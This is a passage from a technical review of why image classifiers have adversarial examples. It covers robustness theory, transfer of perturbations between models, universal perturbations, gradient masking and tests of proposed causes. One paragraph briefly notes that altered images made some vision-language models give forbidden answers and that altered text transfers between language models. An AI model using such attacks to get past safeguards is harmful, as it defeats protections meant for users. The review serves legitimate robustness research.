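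They then trained convolutional networks, linear support vector machines and support vector machines with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel on the symmetric datasets. The RBF kernel compares each new image with stored training images and gives less weight to distant ones. The table shows the average perturbation length that fooled each classifier.

| Dataset | Best classifier | Convolutional network | Linear support vector machine | RBF support vector machine |
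|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional networks classified 98% to 100% of clean test images correctly, but on all 15 datasets they were less robust than the best classifier. Making them wider or deeper didn't help, and neither did training on up to a million images. The networks' vulnerability was therefore not an inevitable result of the data, and Richardson and Weiss conclude that adversarial examples are often an avoidable "bug".

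The RBF results are less impressive than they look. Clean accuracy averaged 95% on the face datasets and was only 86% for brown hair. On some datasets, the attack failed on more than a tenth of the images even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. It probably missed shorter perturbations on other images, so these classifiers may be less robust than they appear in the table.

The data can also contain non-robust features even when the best classifier is robust. Because the noise is so small, even a slight difference between the classes in some direction can predict the label, and a small perturbation can reverse that difference. A network could reach full accuracy using only such directions, and ordinary training does little to make it use the larger differences as well. The experiment therefore shows that the data did not make fragility unavoidable, but patterns in the data may still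 have caused it.

It is also unclear whether real photographs are symmetric in this sense, because Richardson and Weiss built equal noise into their artificial images. Networks trained on their symmetric faces were only about 5 percentage points less accurate on real faces than networks trained on real ones. This shows that the visible content is similar, but the faint variation may still differ. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, RBF support vector machines were again harder to fool than convolutional networks, but their clean accuracy was 7% lower on average. Real photographs may therefore involve a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that the artificial ones lack.

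### Optimal classifiers and robust classifiers

Even if the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs were vulnerable, a robust one could exist. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) gives an example with normal distributions in which the Bayes-optimal classifier makes very few ordinary errors but has a robust error of at least one half. In the same example, a classifier that first projects the input onto suitable directions is robust.

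An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible robust error. In many of the examples in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), its boundary lies near that of the ordinary Bayes classifier. Several classifiers can tie for the lowest robust error but differ in clean accuracy, so choosing well among them could reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness.

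*Mathematical theory of deep learning* points out that even an optimal (Bayes) classifier can have adversarial examples in parts of the input space where no data occur, because errors there don't affect its accuracy.

### Human vision as proof of existence

Bubeck and colleagues, like Borji, count human vision as evidence that a robust classifier exists. The argument is reasonable, but it proves less than it seems to, partly because the attacks on people have been weak. If photographs involve a trade-off between accuracy and robustness like the one in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, people could be robust on a benchmark where a more accurate network could not be. People also learn from far more than 50,000 labelled pictures, so we cannot infer from human vision whether a training set of that size is large enough.

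### Whether the examples identify a robust classifier

Schmidt and colleagues showed that robustness can require many more examples than accuracy. Bubeck and colleagues put an upper limit on that number. If a robust classifier exists among $N$ candidates, the number of examples needed to find a good one grows only with $\log N$, because non-robust candidates soon fail on some of the examples. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound uses about $2^d$ possible distributions, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough in that case.

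For images from a neural-network generator, the number of training images needed grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers. This growth is slower than exponential, but a generator with a million weights could still require millions of images. The result therefore does not show that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved a stronger result using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. In the worst case over data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever perturbations the attacker uses. This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, whose data are unusually easy to classify. In 10,000 dimensions, a classifier needs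 one example to be accurate on their data and on the order of 100 to be robust. The VC dimension of linear classifiers is then about 10,000, so both numbers fall within the worst-case bound.

Whether training finds a robust classifier also depends on the learning method. Robust empirical risk minimisation, the formal version of adversarial training, picks the classifier in a family that makes the fewest errors on the training set under attack. Earlier work had shown that it can fail even when the family contains a perfectly robust classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri apply it to random subsets of the training set, including each example with probability one half, and let the resulting classifiers vote. Poor robust accuracy after adversarial training therefore doesn't prove that there were too few examples. But the exact version of their method uses every possible subset, and they assume that the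 minimisation itself is feasible.

These guarantees assume that the original label remains correct for every permitted perturbation. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) instead defines the correct label as the one the true rule gives the perturbed input, and shows that learning can then be hard even for very simple rules. Suppose an input is positive only if 40 particular bits are all 1. About one in a trillion random inputs is positive, so a learner will almost certainly see only negative examples and cannot know which bits matter. But an attacker who can flip about 20 bits can turn a typical input into a positive one.

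### The law of robustness

Even with enough examples, the network may be too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a family of functions with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions. They proved that any function in the family that fits the examples closely enough has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

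up to logarithmic factors. As before, the Lipschitz constant limits how much the function can amplify a change, here for inputs scaled to a length of about 1. The label noise $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the labels that the inputs cannot predict, and $\epsilon$ is how far the training error falls below it.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples with 3,072 inputs each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the factor $\epsilon/\sigma$, a network needs about 150 million parameters to fit the training set with a Lipschitz constant of 1. With 1.5 million parameters, the Lipschitz constant would be at least 10, and with one parameter per example it would be at least 55.

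The proof assumes isoperimetry, which here means that a smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ then matches $n$ noisy labels with probability only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law. The proof also requires the parameters to be bounded and the output to change smoothly with them.

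About $nd$ parameters are also enough, because a function can store each training image with its label and put a smooth bump of that label's value around the image. But such a function does not usefully predict the labels of images far from the stored ones. The law is therefore about fitting the training set smoothly, and a network can satisfy it without being robust on new images.

The law depends on label noise, because without it a simple smooth rule with few parameters might fit every example. Fitting noisy data closely means memorising the noise, and doing so smoothly takes many parameters. Nakkiran's network for black and white images was also robust until it began to fit the wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law's conclusion does not apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level, and that experiments with early stopping support this. Since MNIST has few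 wrong labels, they tentatively treat the difficult part of the task as noise.

The number of pixels may also be the wrong dimension to use. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for an effective dimension, which reflects how many ways the images vary. If this is about 20 for CIFAR-10, as one estimate by Salvatore and colleagues suggests for a single class, the required number of parameters falls from 150 million to 1 million. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters and is still vulnerable after ordinary training, so size would not be what limits its robustness. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had at most about a billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

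*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that similar laws hold without isoperimetry. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further types of data and gives explicit constants. These constants make it doubtful that the original law meaningfully constrains classifiers for CIFAR-10. For a 1% chance of failure, the version with explicit constants requires $\epsilon$ to be at least 0.78 when $n$ is 50,000. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, this would require more than a quarter of the labels to be wrong. Even then, the bound includes a factor of 1/512, so the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant for a network with 50,000 parameters would be only about 0.1 or less. The constants in the proof may be far from the best possible, but the figure of 150 million describes how the requirement scales and is not a measured threshold.

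Limited network size probably explains some failures of adversarial training, such as those of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. A larger network makes a smooth fit possible but does not ensure that training finds one.

### When finding a robust classifier takes too long

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and the data suffice, but a broad class of algorithms cannot find it in a reasonable time. The construction starts with two distributions on the number line, each made of narrow peaks under a bell-shaped outline. The peaks of one lie between those of the other. Both match a normal distribution in mean, variance and many higher moments, so an algorithm cannot tell them apart using simple averages.

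They then choose some hidden directions in a space of $d$ dimensions. Along these directions, each class follows a different one of the two distributions. In every other direction, both classes are normally distributed. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can tell which set of peaks an input falls on, and a small perturbation cannot move the input to the other set along enough of these directions to change its classification. Finally, they add a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. A linear classifier easily learns to use this coordinate, but an attacker allowed perturbations larger than $\rho$ can erase the difference.

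A number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to identify the hidden directions, but checking the exponentially many possibilities would take far too long. The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data. These include gradient descent, since the gradient of the training loss is an average over examples. Even if the averages are extremely precise, such an algorithm needs exponentially many of them, because each one gives information about only a tiny share of the possible directions.

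The added coordinate is a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and training relies on it because the robust pattern is too hard to find. This is neither a standard data explanation, because an accurate and robust classifier exists and the examples identify it, nor a standard model explanation, because changing the network or the loss would not help as long as training used only averages.

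Bubeck and colleagues' construction is very artificial, and they consider the most important open question to be whether robust learning is also hard on natural data. On their task, efficient algorithms do almost no better than guessing under attack, whereas adversarially trained networks do far better than that on CIFAR-10. Robust learning on photographs therefore can't be this hard, although a milder hardness might explain some of the vulnerability that remains.

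Later work replaced the restriction to averages with assumptions from cryptography. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses two classes of bit strings, one random and the other produced by a generator whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. Someone with the key can tell the classes apart, but an algorithm that efficiently learned to do so would break a standard cryptographic assumption. An added coordinate again makes classifying unperturbed inputs easy. The result applies to every efficient learning algorithm, and the robust classifier was supposed to tolerate very large perturbations.

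Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a flaw in this last claim. The classifier that uses the key has to try every combination of flipped bits, so it runs efficiently only if the attacker flips a small, fixed number of them. They repaired the construction with error-correcting codes, which add enough redundancy to recover the original string even after an attacker flips an eighth of the bits. They also built tasks for which robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to use.

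Degwekar and colleagues also show a converse, which is their most relevant result for photographs. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient algorithm can learn one, the task can be used to build cryptography. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification had this property, so they suggest that robust classifiers for natural tasks can probably be learned efficiently. However, their definition of hardness requires a single efficient attack that leaves every efficiently learned classifier no better than chance. An image task on which robust accuracy could not rise above 80%, for example, would not count as hard.

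*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes a hardness result for a less exotic kind of classifier, one that uses the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Under $L_\infty$ attacks, learning to do even slightly better than chance can be computationally intractable when a perfectly robust classifier of this kind exists. This is also a worst-case result, so it does not establish whether photographs are among the hard cases.

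On Richardson and Weiss's datasets, RBF support vector machines learned classifiers that were fairly accurate and much more robust than the convolutional networks. They used the same training images and a standard, efficient algorithm, so neither a shortage of data nor computational hardness can explain most of the networks' vulnerability on those datasets. The remaining explanations are the networks themselves and the way they were trained.

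## Why the same perturbation fools different models

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that those made for one model also fool another. An accident of one network's training could not explain this, so the models must share the cause, which could be the data, the training method or some feature of their design. Transfer therefore helps to tell the explanations apart.

An adversarial example passes the weaker test of transfer if the second model also misclassifies it, and the stricter test if both models give it the same wrong label. With ten classes, two models that picked wrong labels independently and evenly would agree on only 11% of the examples they both misclassified.

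### What each explanation predicts

The linear argument starts from a given classifier's weights, so it does not by itself explain why the same perturbation would fool a second classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues also hypothesize that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. They expect this classifier to have similar weights even when it is trained on different subsets of the data. The weights need to match only partly for a perturbation to transfer. In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs and weights of 0.01 or −0.01, an attack with a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by 0.96. If only 60% of a second classifier's weights have the same signs as the first's, the same perturbation shifts its score by 0.19, which is still 11 times the typical effect of random noise.

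If non-robust features cause adversarial examples, models that learn the same non-robust features should be fooled by the same perturbations. A model that cannot learn a feature should be unaffected by perturbations that reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues expect most pairs of models to learn similar features because these come from the data.

Gorton and Lewis believe that superposition can also explain transfer. This requires features to overlap in similar ways in both networks. Otherwise, the faint features that together activate "ostrich" in one network would activate something else in the other.

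High-dimensional geometry predicts that each model has errors close to most inputs, but not that different models have errors in the same places. Suppose, for example, that two classifiers on the sphere in 500 dimensions each make their errors around a different, randomly chosen pole. The directions from the centre to the two poles are almost perpendicular, so moving a point towards one set of errors hardly changes its distance from the other.

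Explanations based on random weights predict that adversarial examples will not transfer between models. Two networks with independently drawn weights have nearly perpendicular gradients. When the data lie in a flat subspace, training leaves part of each network's weights unchanged, and the gradients from those parts are also nearly perpendicular.

### Agreement on the wrong label

Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed MNIST digits to fool a maxout network and tested two simpler models on the ones it misclassified. The linear classifier gave the maxout network's wrong label for 54.6% of these images, and the RBF network, which responds strongly only near learned centres, did so for 16.0%. Much of the difference arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. On the images that each model itself got wrong, the linear classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF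 network 54.3%.

The high agreement with the linear classifier fits their hypothesis. They attribute the RBF network's agreement to its partly linear behaviour, since it matched the linear classifier's label 53.6% of the time. But any two classifiers may tend to confuse digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, so the right baseline is probably above 11%. Models that shared non-robust features would also agree.

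"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports stronger evidence that adversarial examples are not caused by accidents of training. The experiment used an ensemble of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images. Perturbations computed for a single network gave the whole ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, close to the 91.1% from perturbations computed for all twelve.

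### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perpendicular directions lead to an adversarial example for the same image. With a budget $\epsilon$ and a flat boundary at distance $r$, a direction works only if its cosine with the shortest route is at least $r/\epsilon$. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so there are at most

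$$k=\left(\frac{\epsilon}{r}\right)^2$$

such directions, as long as the input has that many dimensions. A budget five times the margin allows 25.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports that, for a fully connected network on MNIST, an average of 44.28 directions per image fooled the network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random perturbations from the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With two convolutional networks, 15.18 directions fooled the first and only 2.24 of them transferred to the second. The perturbations were limited to an $L_2$ length of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel, which is large enough to see. A smaller limit would give fewer directions.

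They also measured how far apart the boundaries of different models are. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was 1.64 from a typical digit, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first. An attack that goes slightly further than necessary to fool the first network therefore usually crosses both boundaries. For most pairs of models, including logistic regression and neural networks, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions towards digits of another class.

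When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap between the boundaries grew only to 0.63. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this training mostly damaged the gradient an attacker relies on and left the boundary roughly where it was. The adversarially trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues showed the same effect, with a slightly higher error rate on perturbations computed from an ordinary network (19.6%) than on those computed from its own gradient (17.9%).

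A perturbation can transfer even when it is computed without a model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the 3s and the 7s in MNIST, then shifted each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class, along the line between the two averages.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
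| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The digits remained easy to read. Since only the data determined the shift, the models must have learned something in common from it. Feature averaging predicts this result, because a network that averages the patterns of each class is most sensitive to the difference between the averages. The convolutional network resisted the shift better, so its decisions depend less on that difference. A similar shift in a malware dataset changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average and reduced a linear model's accuracy from over 94% to 65%.

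### A task on which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues then changed the data so that two models would learn different features. On unmodified images of 3s and 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier. They added a two-pixel mark to the centre of each image, allowing pixel values to be negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

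Neither of the mark's two pixels predicts the class alone, so the linear classifier ignored the mark. The product of the pixels predicts the class perfectly, and the quadratic classifier learned to rely on it. Flipping the sign of the two pixels fooled only the quadratic classifier, and the usual perturbations fooled only the linear one. Both models were accurate, but their adversarial examples did not transfer between them.

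This result is expected if adversarial examples exploit non-robust features and the models learn different patterns. It also shows that two accurate but fragile models need not share adversarial examples. However, the task is artificial, and nobody knows how often photographs contain patterns that one kind of model uses and another ignores.

### Do networks share their fragile features?

Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction on natural images. They trained five architectures on the stricter version of their relabelled images, with perturbations computed for a ResNet-50. They then compared each architecture's accuracy on ordinary test images with how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. The architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled by them more often. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same pattern,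 since they did not transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them.

Five architectures are a small sample, and the correlation could have another cause. An architecture that tends to form decision boundaries like a ResNet-50's would do well on the relabelled images and also be easy to fool, whether or not the patterns in the perturbations are useful.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, pointed out that earlier transfer studies had mostly used small datasets. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, ran a harder test with larger networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They required the second network to give the exact wrong label that the attacker had chosen. They perturbed 1,000 photographs by up to 16/255 per pixel value to fool ResNet-50 networks, some of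 which had undergone adversarial training with small $L_2$ budgets. The table gives the share of photographs to which each target network assigned the chosen label.

| Target network | Ordinary source | Source trained with budget 0.1 | Source trained with budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
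| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a whole photograph, changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a brightness step. Yet training with this budget nearly doubled transfer to VGG16 and raised transfer to ViT more than eightfold.

To test whether networks share features in general, Springer and colleagues altered photographs so that the source network's second-to-last layer responded to them as it did to a different picture. They then checked whether another network also responded similarly to the two pictures. On a scale where 1 means identical responses, the similarity in VGG16 was 0.33 when the source was an ordinary network, 0.53 when the source had a training budget of 0.1, and 0.33 again when the budget was 5. They conclude that ordinary networks may not share many features, and that their adversarial examples transfer through a small overlap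 or a few very vulnerable features.

These results weaken the claim that most pairs of models learn similar non-robust features, and they make more sense if fragility is a matter of degree. The most fragile patterns may differ from network to network, and slight adversarial training removes them from the source model, leaving patterns that are less fragile and more widely shared. When adversarial training uses large perturbations, the source model also stops using many of the patterns that ordinary networks rely on, so its adversarial examples transfer to them less often.

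A low transfer rate can also result from a weak attack. Changing only the attack's loss function raised the ordinary source's transfer rate to VGG16 from 9.6% to 40.0%, so these rates are better read as lower limits on what the networks share.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar effect with more varied sources. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small ones to attack eight larger ones. Ordinary targets had an accuracy of 32.88% against perturbations from ordinary sources and 26.58% against those from adversarially trained sources. For adversarially trained targets, accuracy was 48.09% and 13.16%, respectively. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives networks similar robust features and therefore a shared weakness. The perturbation budget of 16/255 was large enough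 that some perturbations may have changed what the picture shows, in which case the networks were responding to visible content.

### One perturbation for most images

A universal perturbation is a single small change that fools a network on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), the definition has two conditions:

$$\|v\|\le\xi,\qquad \Pr_x\big[f(x+v)\ne f(x)\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

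The perturbation $v$ stays within a size limit $\xi$ and changes the label of all but a share $\delta$ of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built it by going through a collection of images one at a time. Whenever the perturbation so far left an image's label unchanged, they added the smallest extra change that would alter the label, then brought the total back within the limit.

With each pixel value changed by at most 10 brightness steps, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. A perturbation computed for one of the six architectures tested also changed between 39% and 74% of another's labels, with the highest rates between networks of similar design. A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

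If the boundary had unrelated orientations around different images, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one. By the $\sqrt d\,r$ rule, that length would be about 20,000 when pixel values run from 0 to 255. But a length of 2,000 was enough, which is about 4% of the length of a typical image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the shortest paths from many images to a model's decision boundary. Most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images. A random vector of length 2,000 from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace changed the labels of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for one from the whole space. The boundary therefore has similar orientations around many images, and a small sample of images is enough to find them.

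A linear classifier would behave in much the same way, because a given perturbation changes its scores by the same amounts for every image. Most images should then move to the few labels whose scores rise the most. In GoogLeNet, a few dominant labels did replace most of the others, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. Repeating the procedure with the photographs in a different order gave nearly perpendicular perturbations, so there are many directions in which a single perturbation can change the network's labels for many images.

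A later paper by the same group, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), adds curvature to this account. Around many images, the boundary curves in the same directions, and the paper proves that small universal perturbations exist when this happens. If the boundary bends around an image, even a move parallel to the nearest part of the boundary can reach it.

Neither version explains why training produces these shared directions, or why different networks have similar ones. Features could explain both. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes an experiment that compared a network's scores for a perturbed photograph with its scores for the photograph alone and the perturbation alone. The scores for the perturbed photograph were much closer to those for the perturbation than to those for the original photograph, as if the perturbation were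 the main content of the picture and the photograph were background.

### Same answers, different internal representations

Transfer also fails between some recent models. In two earlier studies, altered images made one vision-language model (a model that reads images and text) give forbidden answers but did not work on others. Altered text, however, often transfers between language models. These attacks are related to adversarial examples but are not meant to produce a wrong label.

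Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that whether a perturbation transfers between models depends on whether it is applied to the input or to a hidden representation. Suppose a network computes a hidden representation $\phi(x)$ and a score $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network rotates the representation and adjusts its final weights to compensate, so both networks give every input the same score. Any change to the input therefore affects both scores equally. But a change $\delta$ made directly to the representation shifts the first score by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, where $Q$ is the inverse of the rotation. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best attack on the first network's representation typically shifts the second network's score by about 4% as much, and is equally likely to shift it in the intended direction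 or the opposite one.

They tested this with ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of the input transferred between them, but perturbations of hidden layers mostly did not, except for some at the first layer. In many vision-language models, a separate network processes the image and an adapter passes the result to the language model, so Gupta and colleagues regard an altered image as a change to the language model's internal representation. In their experiments, altered images transferred only between models with closely aligned representations. Altered text could transfer, but its success rate on other models ranged from 0 to 100%.

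The mathematics does not fully support the comparison with images. Pixels are still an input, and two models that computed the same function of the pixels would be fooled by the same picture. So when an attack fools one model but not another, either the models respond differently to small changes in an image or the attack was too specialised to the first model.

In superposition, interference between features depends on the angles between their directions, and the rotation in the earlier example leaves those angles unchanged. So two networks can store their features in different directions and still share adversarial examples, as long as the same features overlap. Gorton and Lewis found strikingly similar patterns of overlap in ordinary and adversarially trained toy models with equally rare features. But the features in these models were interchangeable, so nothing in the data determined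 which ones should overlap. It is still unknown whether independently trained image classifiers overlap the same features.

### Which explanations need an extra assumption

Transfer between models is hardest to explain by chance. Random starting weights and memorised noise may cause adversarial examples that fool only one network, such as Nakkiran's, but they cannot explain why perturbations transfer between networks with different seeds, architectures or training images. High-dimensional geometry can explain transfer only if something else makes different models err in the same places. Boundary tilting doesn't fully explain transfer either, because two models' boundaries can tilt in opposite ways along the same low-variance direction.

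The linear argument correctly predicts that different models agree on wrong labels, but only if we also assume that they learn similar weights. That assumption is really about the data, and it works less well for modern networks, since ordinary ResNet-50 perturbations almost never made CLIP predict the intended label. The explanation from non-robust features needs the fewest added assumptions. It predicts both that perturbations transfer and that they fail to transfer on the marked digits, but it still requires the architectures to learn the same features, which Springer and colleagues found to be only partly true.

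Transfer is not enough to choose between linearity and non-robust features as explanations, because both can be true at once. A network may learn fragile patterns from the data and respond to them almost linearly. The shift between the average 3 and the average 7 fits both explanations, since it follows a pattern in the data and works best on the linear model.

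## What attempts to remove adversarial examples reveal about their cause

Attempts to remove adversarial examples test the explanations more directly than transfer does. If an explanation is correct, robust accuracy should rise when the proposed cause is weakened and fall when it is strengthened.

A remedy can work without acting on the cause. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin does not cause them. The success of adversarial training is weak evidence for any one explanation, because nearly all of them predict that training on attacks will help. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* points out that researchers who propose a defence usually show that robustness rises when they reduce a supposed cause, but do not check that it falls when they strengthen that cause. A failed remedy is evidence against a supposed cause only if someone has checked that the remedy removed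 it.

### Gradient masking

Many remedies seemed to work only because of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient from the attacker without moving the decision boundary away from the data. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and useless to PGD. But the levels are 17 brightness steps apart, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push nearly any pixel value past the midpoint between two levels, so that it rounds to the neighbouring one. The rest of the network then receives a change of 17 steps instead of 8. Rounding gives real protection only when pixel values lie far from these midpoints, as in the nearly black and white digits of MNIST.

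An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. If the defence uses rounding, the attacker can keep the rounding when running the network forwards but leave it out when computing the gradient. If the defence uses random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Some attacks search for a perturbation without using gradients.

The RobustBench leaderboard tries to exclude defences that mask gradients by accepting only those that generally have non-zero input gradients, use no randomness and do not solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, explain that defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder. BANG and the defence modelled on eye movements both did this.

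Some weak defences still meet the rules, and stronger attacks have exposed them. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack for a network that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Further attacks, including 30 runs of one that uses no gradients, reduced this to 7.40%. Other entries have almost no robust accuracy even under AutoAttack alone, including a defence based on manifold regularisation (1.35%), one that restricts the network's hidden space (0.28%) and one that trains the network to form clusters (0.00%). These figures are evidence against the defences, but the ideas behind them could still be right if the defences did not change the networks as intended.

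### Six controlled tests

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* tests six possible causes, each by changing one part of the model or the data and comparing the results. The first, second, third and fifth tests use MNIST, the fourth uses CIFAR-10, and the sixth uses three datasets made for that test.

| Supposed cause | What changed | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Stronger penalties on large weights | Lower confidence, no clear effect on accuracy |
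| Probabilities that must add up to 1 | A separate probability for each digit | Lower confidence; accuracy higher for budgets below 0.1 and lower above |
| Both of these together | A final layer that measures distance from learned centres | Higher accuracy, falling confidence |
| Connected class regions | Training without the hardest images | Higher accuracy |
| Many classes | Two to ten digits | Lower accuracy with more digits |
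| Classes that lie close together | Three kinds of image, 11 classes each | Lower accuracy when classes are closer |

All the tests use the one-step fast gradient sign method, a weak attack chosen because a strong one might hide the differences between models. But a weak attack cannot rule out gradient masking. This matters most for the third test, where the new final layer responds strongly only near its learned centres, like the RBF networks of Goodfellow and colleagues. Far from the centres its gradient is tiny, which might be enough to make a one-step attack fail.

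The first test does not isolate linearity either. A penalty on large weights shrinks them but can leave the network just as linear. If all the network's scores shrink by the same factor, its confidence falls and its decisions stay the same, which is close to what the experiment found. The first two tests are therefore evidence about why networks are so confident in their mistakes, rather than why they make those mistakes.

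The fourth test trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes through the data, then trained a larger network without the images that all ten got wrong. The larger network was more accurate under attack than networks trained on the full set or on a set with the same number of images removed at random, and slightly less accurate on clean images. The paper's hypothesis is that hard images make a network form narrow bridges between regions of the same class, and that these bridges pass close to other images. The result fits this hypothesis, but it also fits the simpler one that memorising odd or mislabelled images makes a network vulnerable to attack, as in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images.

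The fifth test increased the number of digits while keeping the total at 10,000 training images. Robustness fell, partly because an attacker facing ten classes has nine wrong answers to aim for instead of one. This does not conflict with the finding that networks trained on ten labels were more robust than those trained on two, because the test behind that finding did not count confusing two digits from the same group as an error.

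The last test has the best design because it both strengthens and weakens the supposed cause. The first of its three datasets contains ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the second, each class is a photo-editing style applied to the same pictures, so images from different classes can be nearly identical. In the third, each class is random noise within a narrow band of brightness, such as 0 to 23 for the first class and 24 to 47 for the second. A classifier that averaged all the pixels in these noise images could withstand a change of almost 12 brightness levels to every pixel. ResNet-50 networks were most robust on the brightness bands and least robust on the styles, and they became less robust when the bands overlapped.

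The distance between classes therefore limits how robust a classifier can be. But photographs of different objects usually differ by much more than the size of an adversarial perturbation. On the artificial faces that Richardson and Weiss used, for example, convolutional networks had margins less than a third as large as the data allowed, and the closeness of classes cannot explain that gap.

### Linearity, curvature and margin

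Several defences act directly on the geometry of the loss or the decision boundary. The table gives their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from RobustBench, for perturbations of up to 8/255. The two numbers after "WideResNet" are the network's depth and width.

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
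| Making the loss locally linear | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| Maximising the margin in input space | WideResNet-28-4 | 84.36% | 41.44% |
| Reducing curvature | ResNet-18 | 83.11% | 38.50% |

It may seem odd that making the loss more linear helps, since Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity for adversarial examples. Let $\gamma$ be the largest difference, anywhere within the budget, between the loss and its linear approximation at the clean image. Then no $L_\infty$ perturbation can raise the loss above

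$$L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1+\gamma .$$

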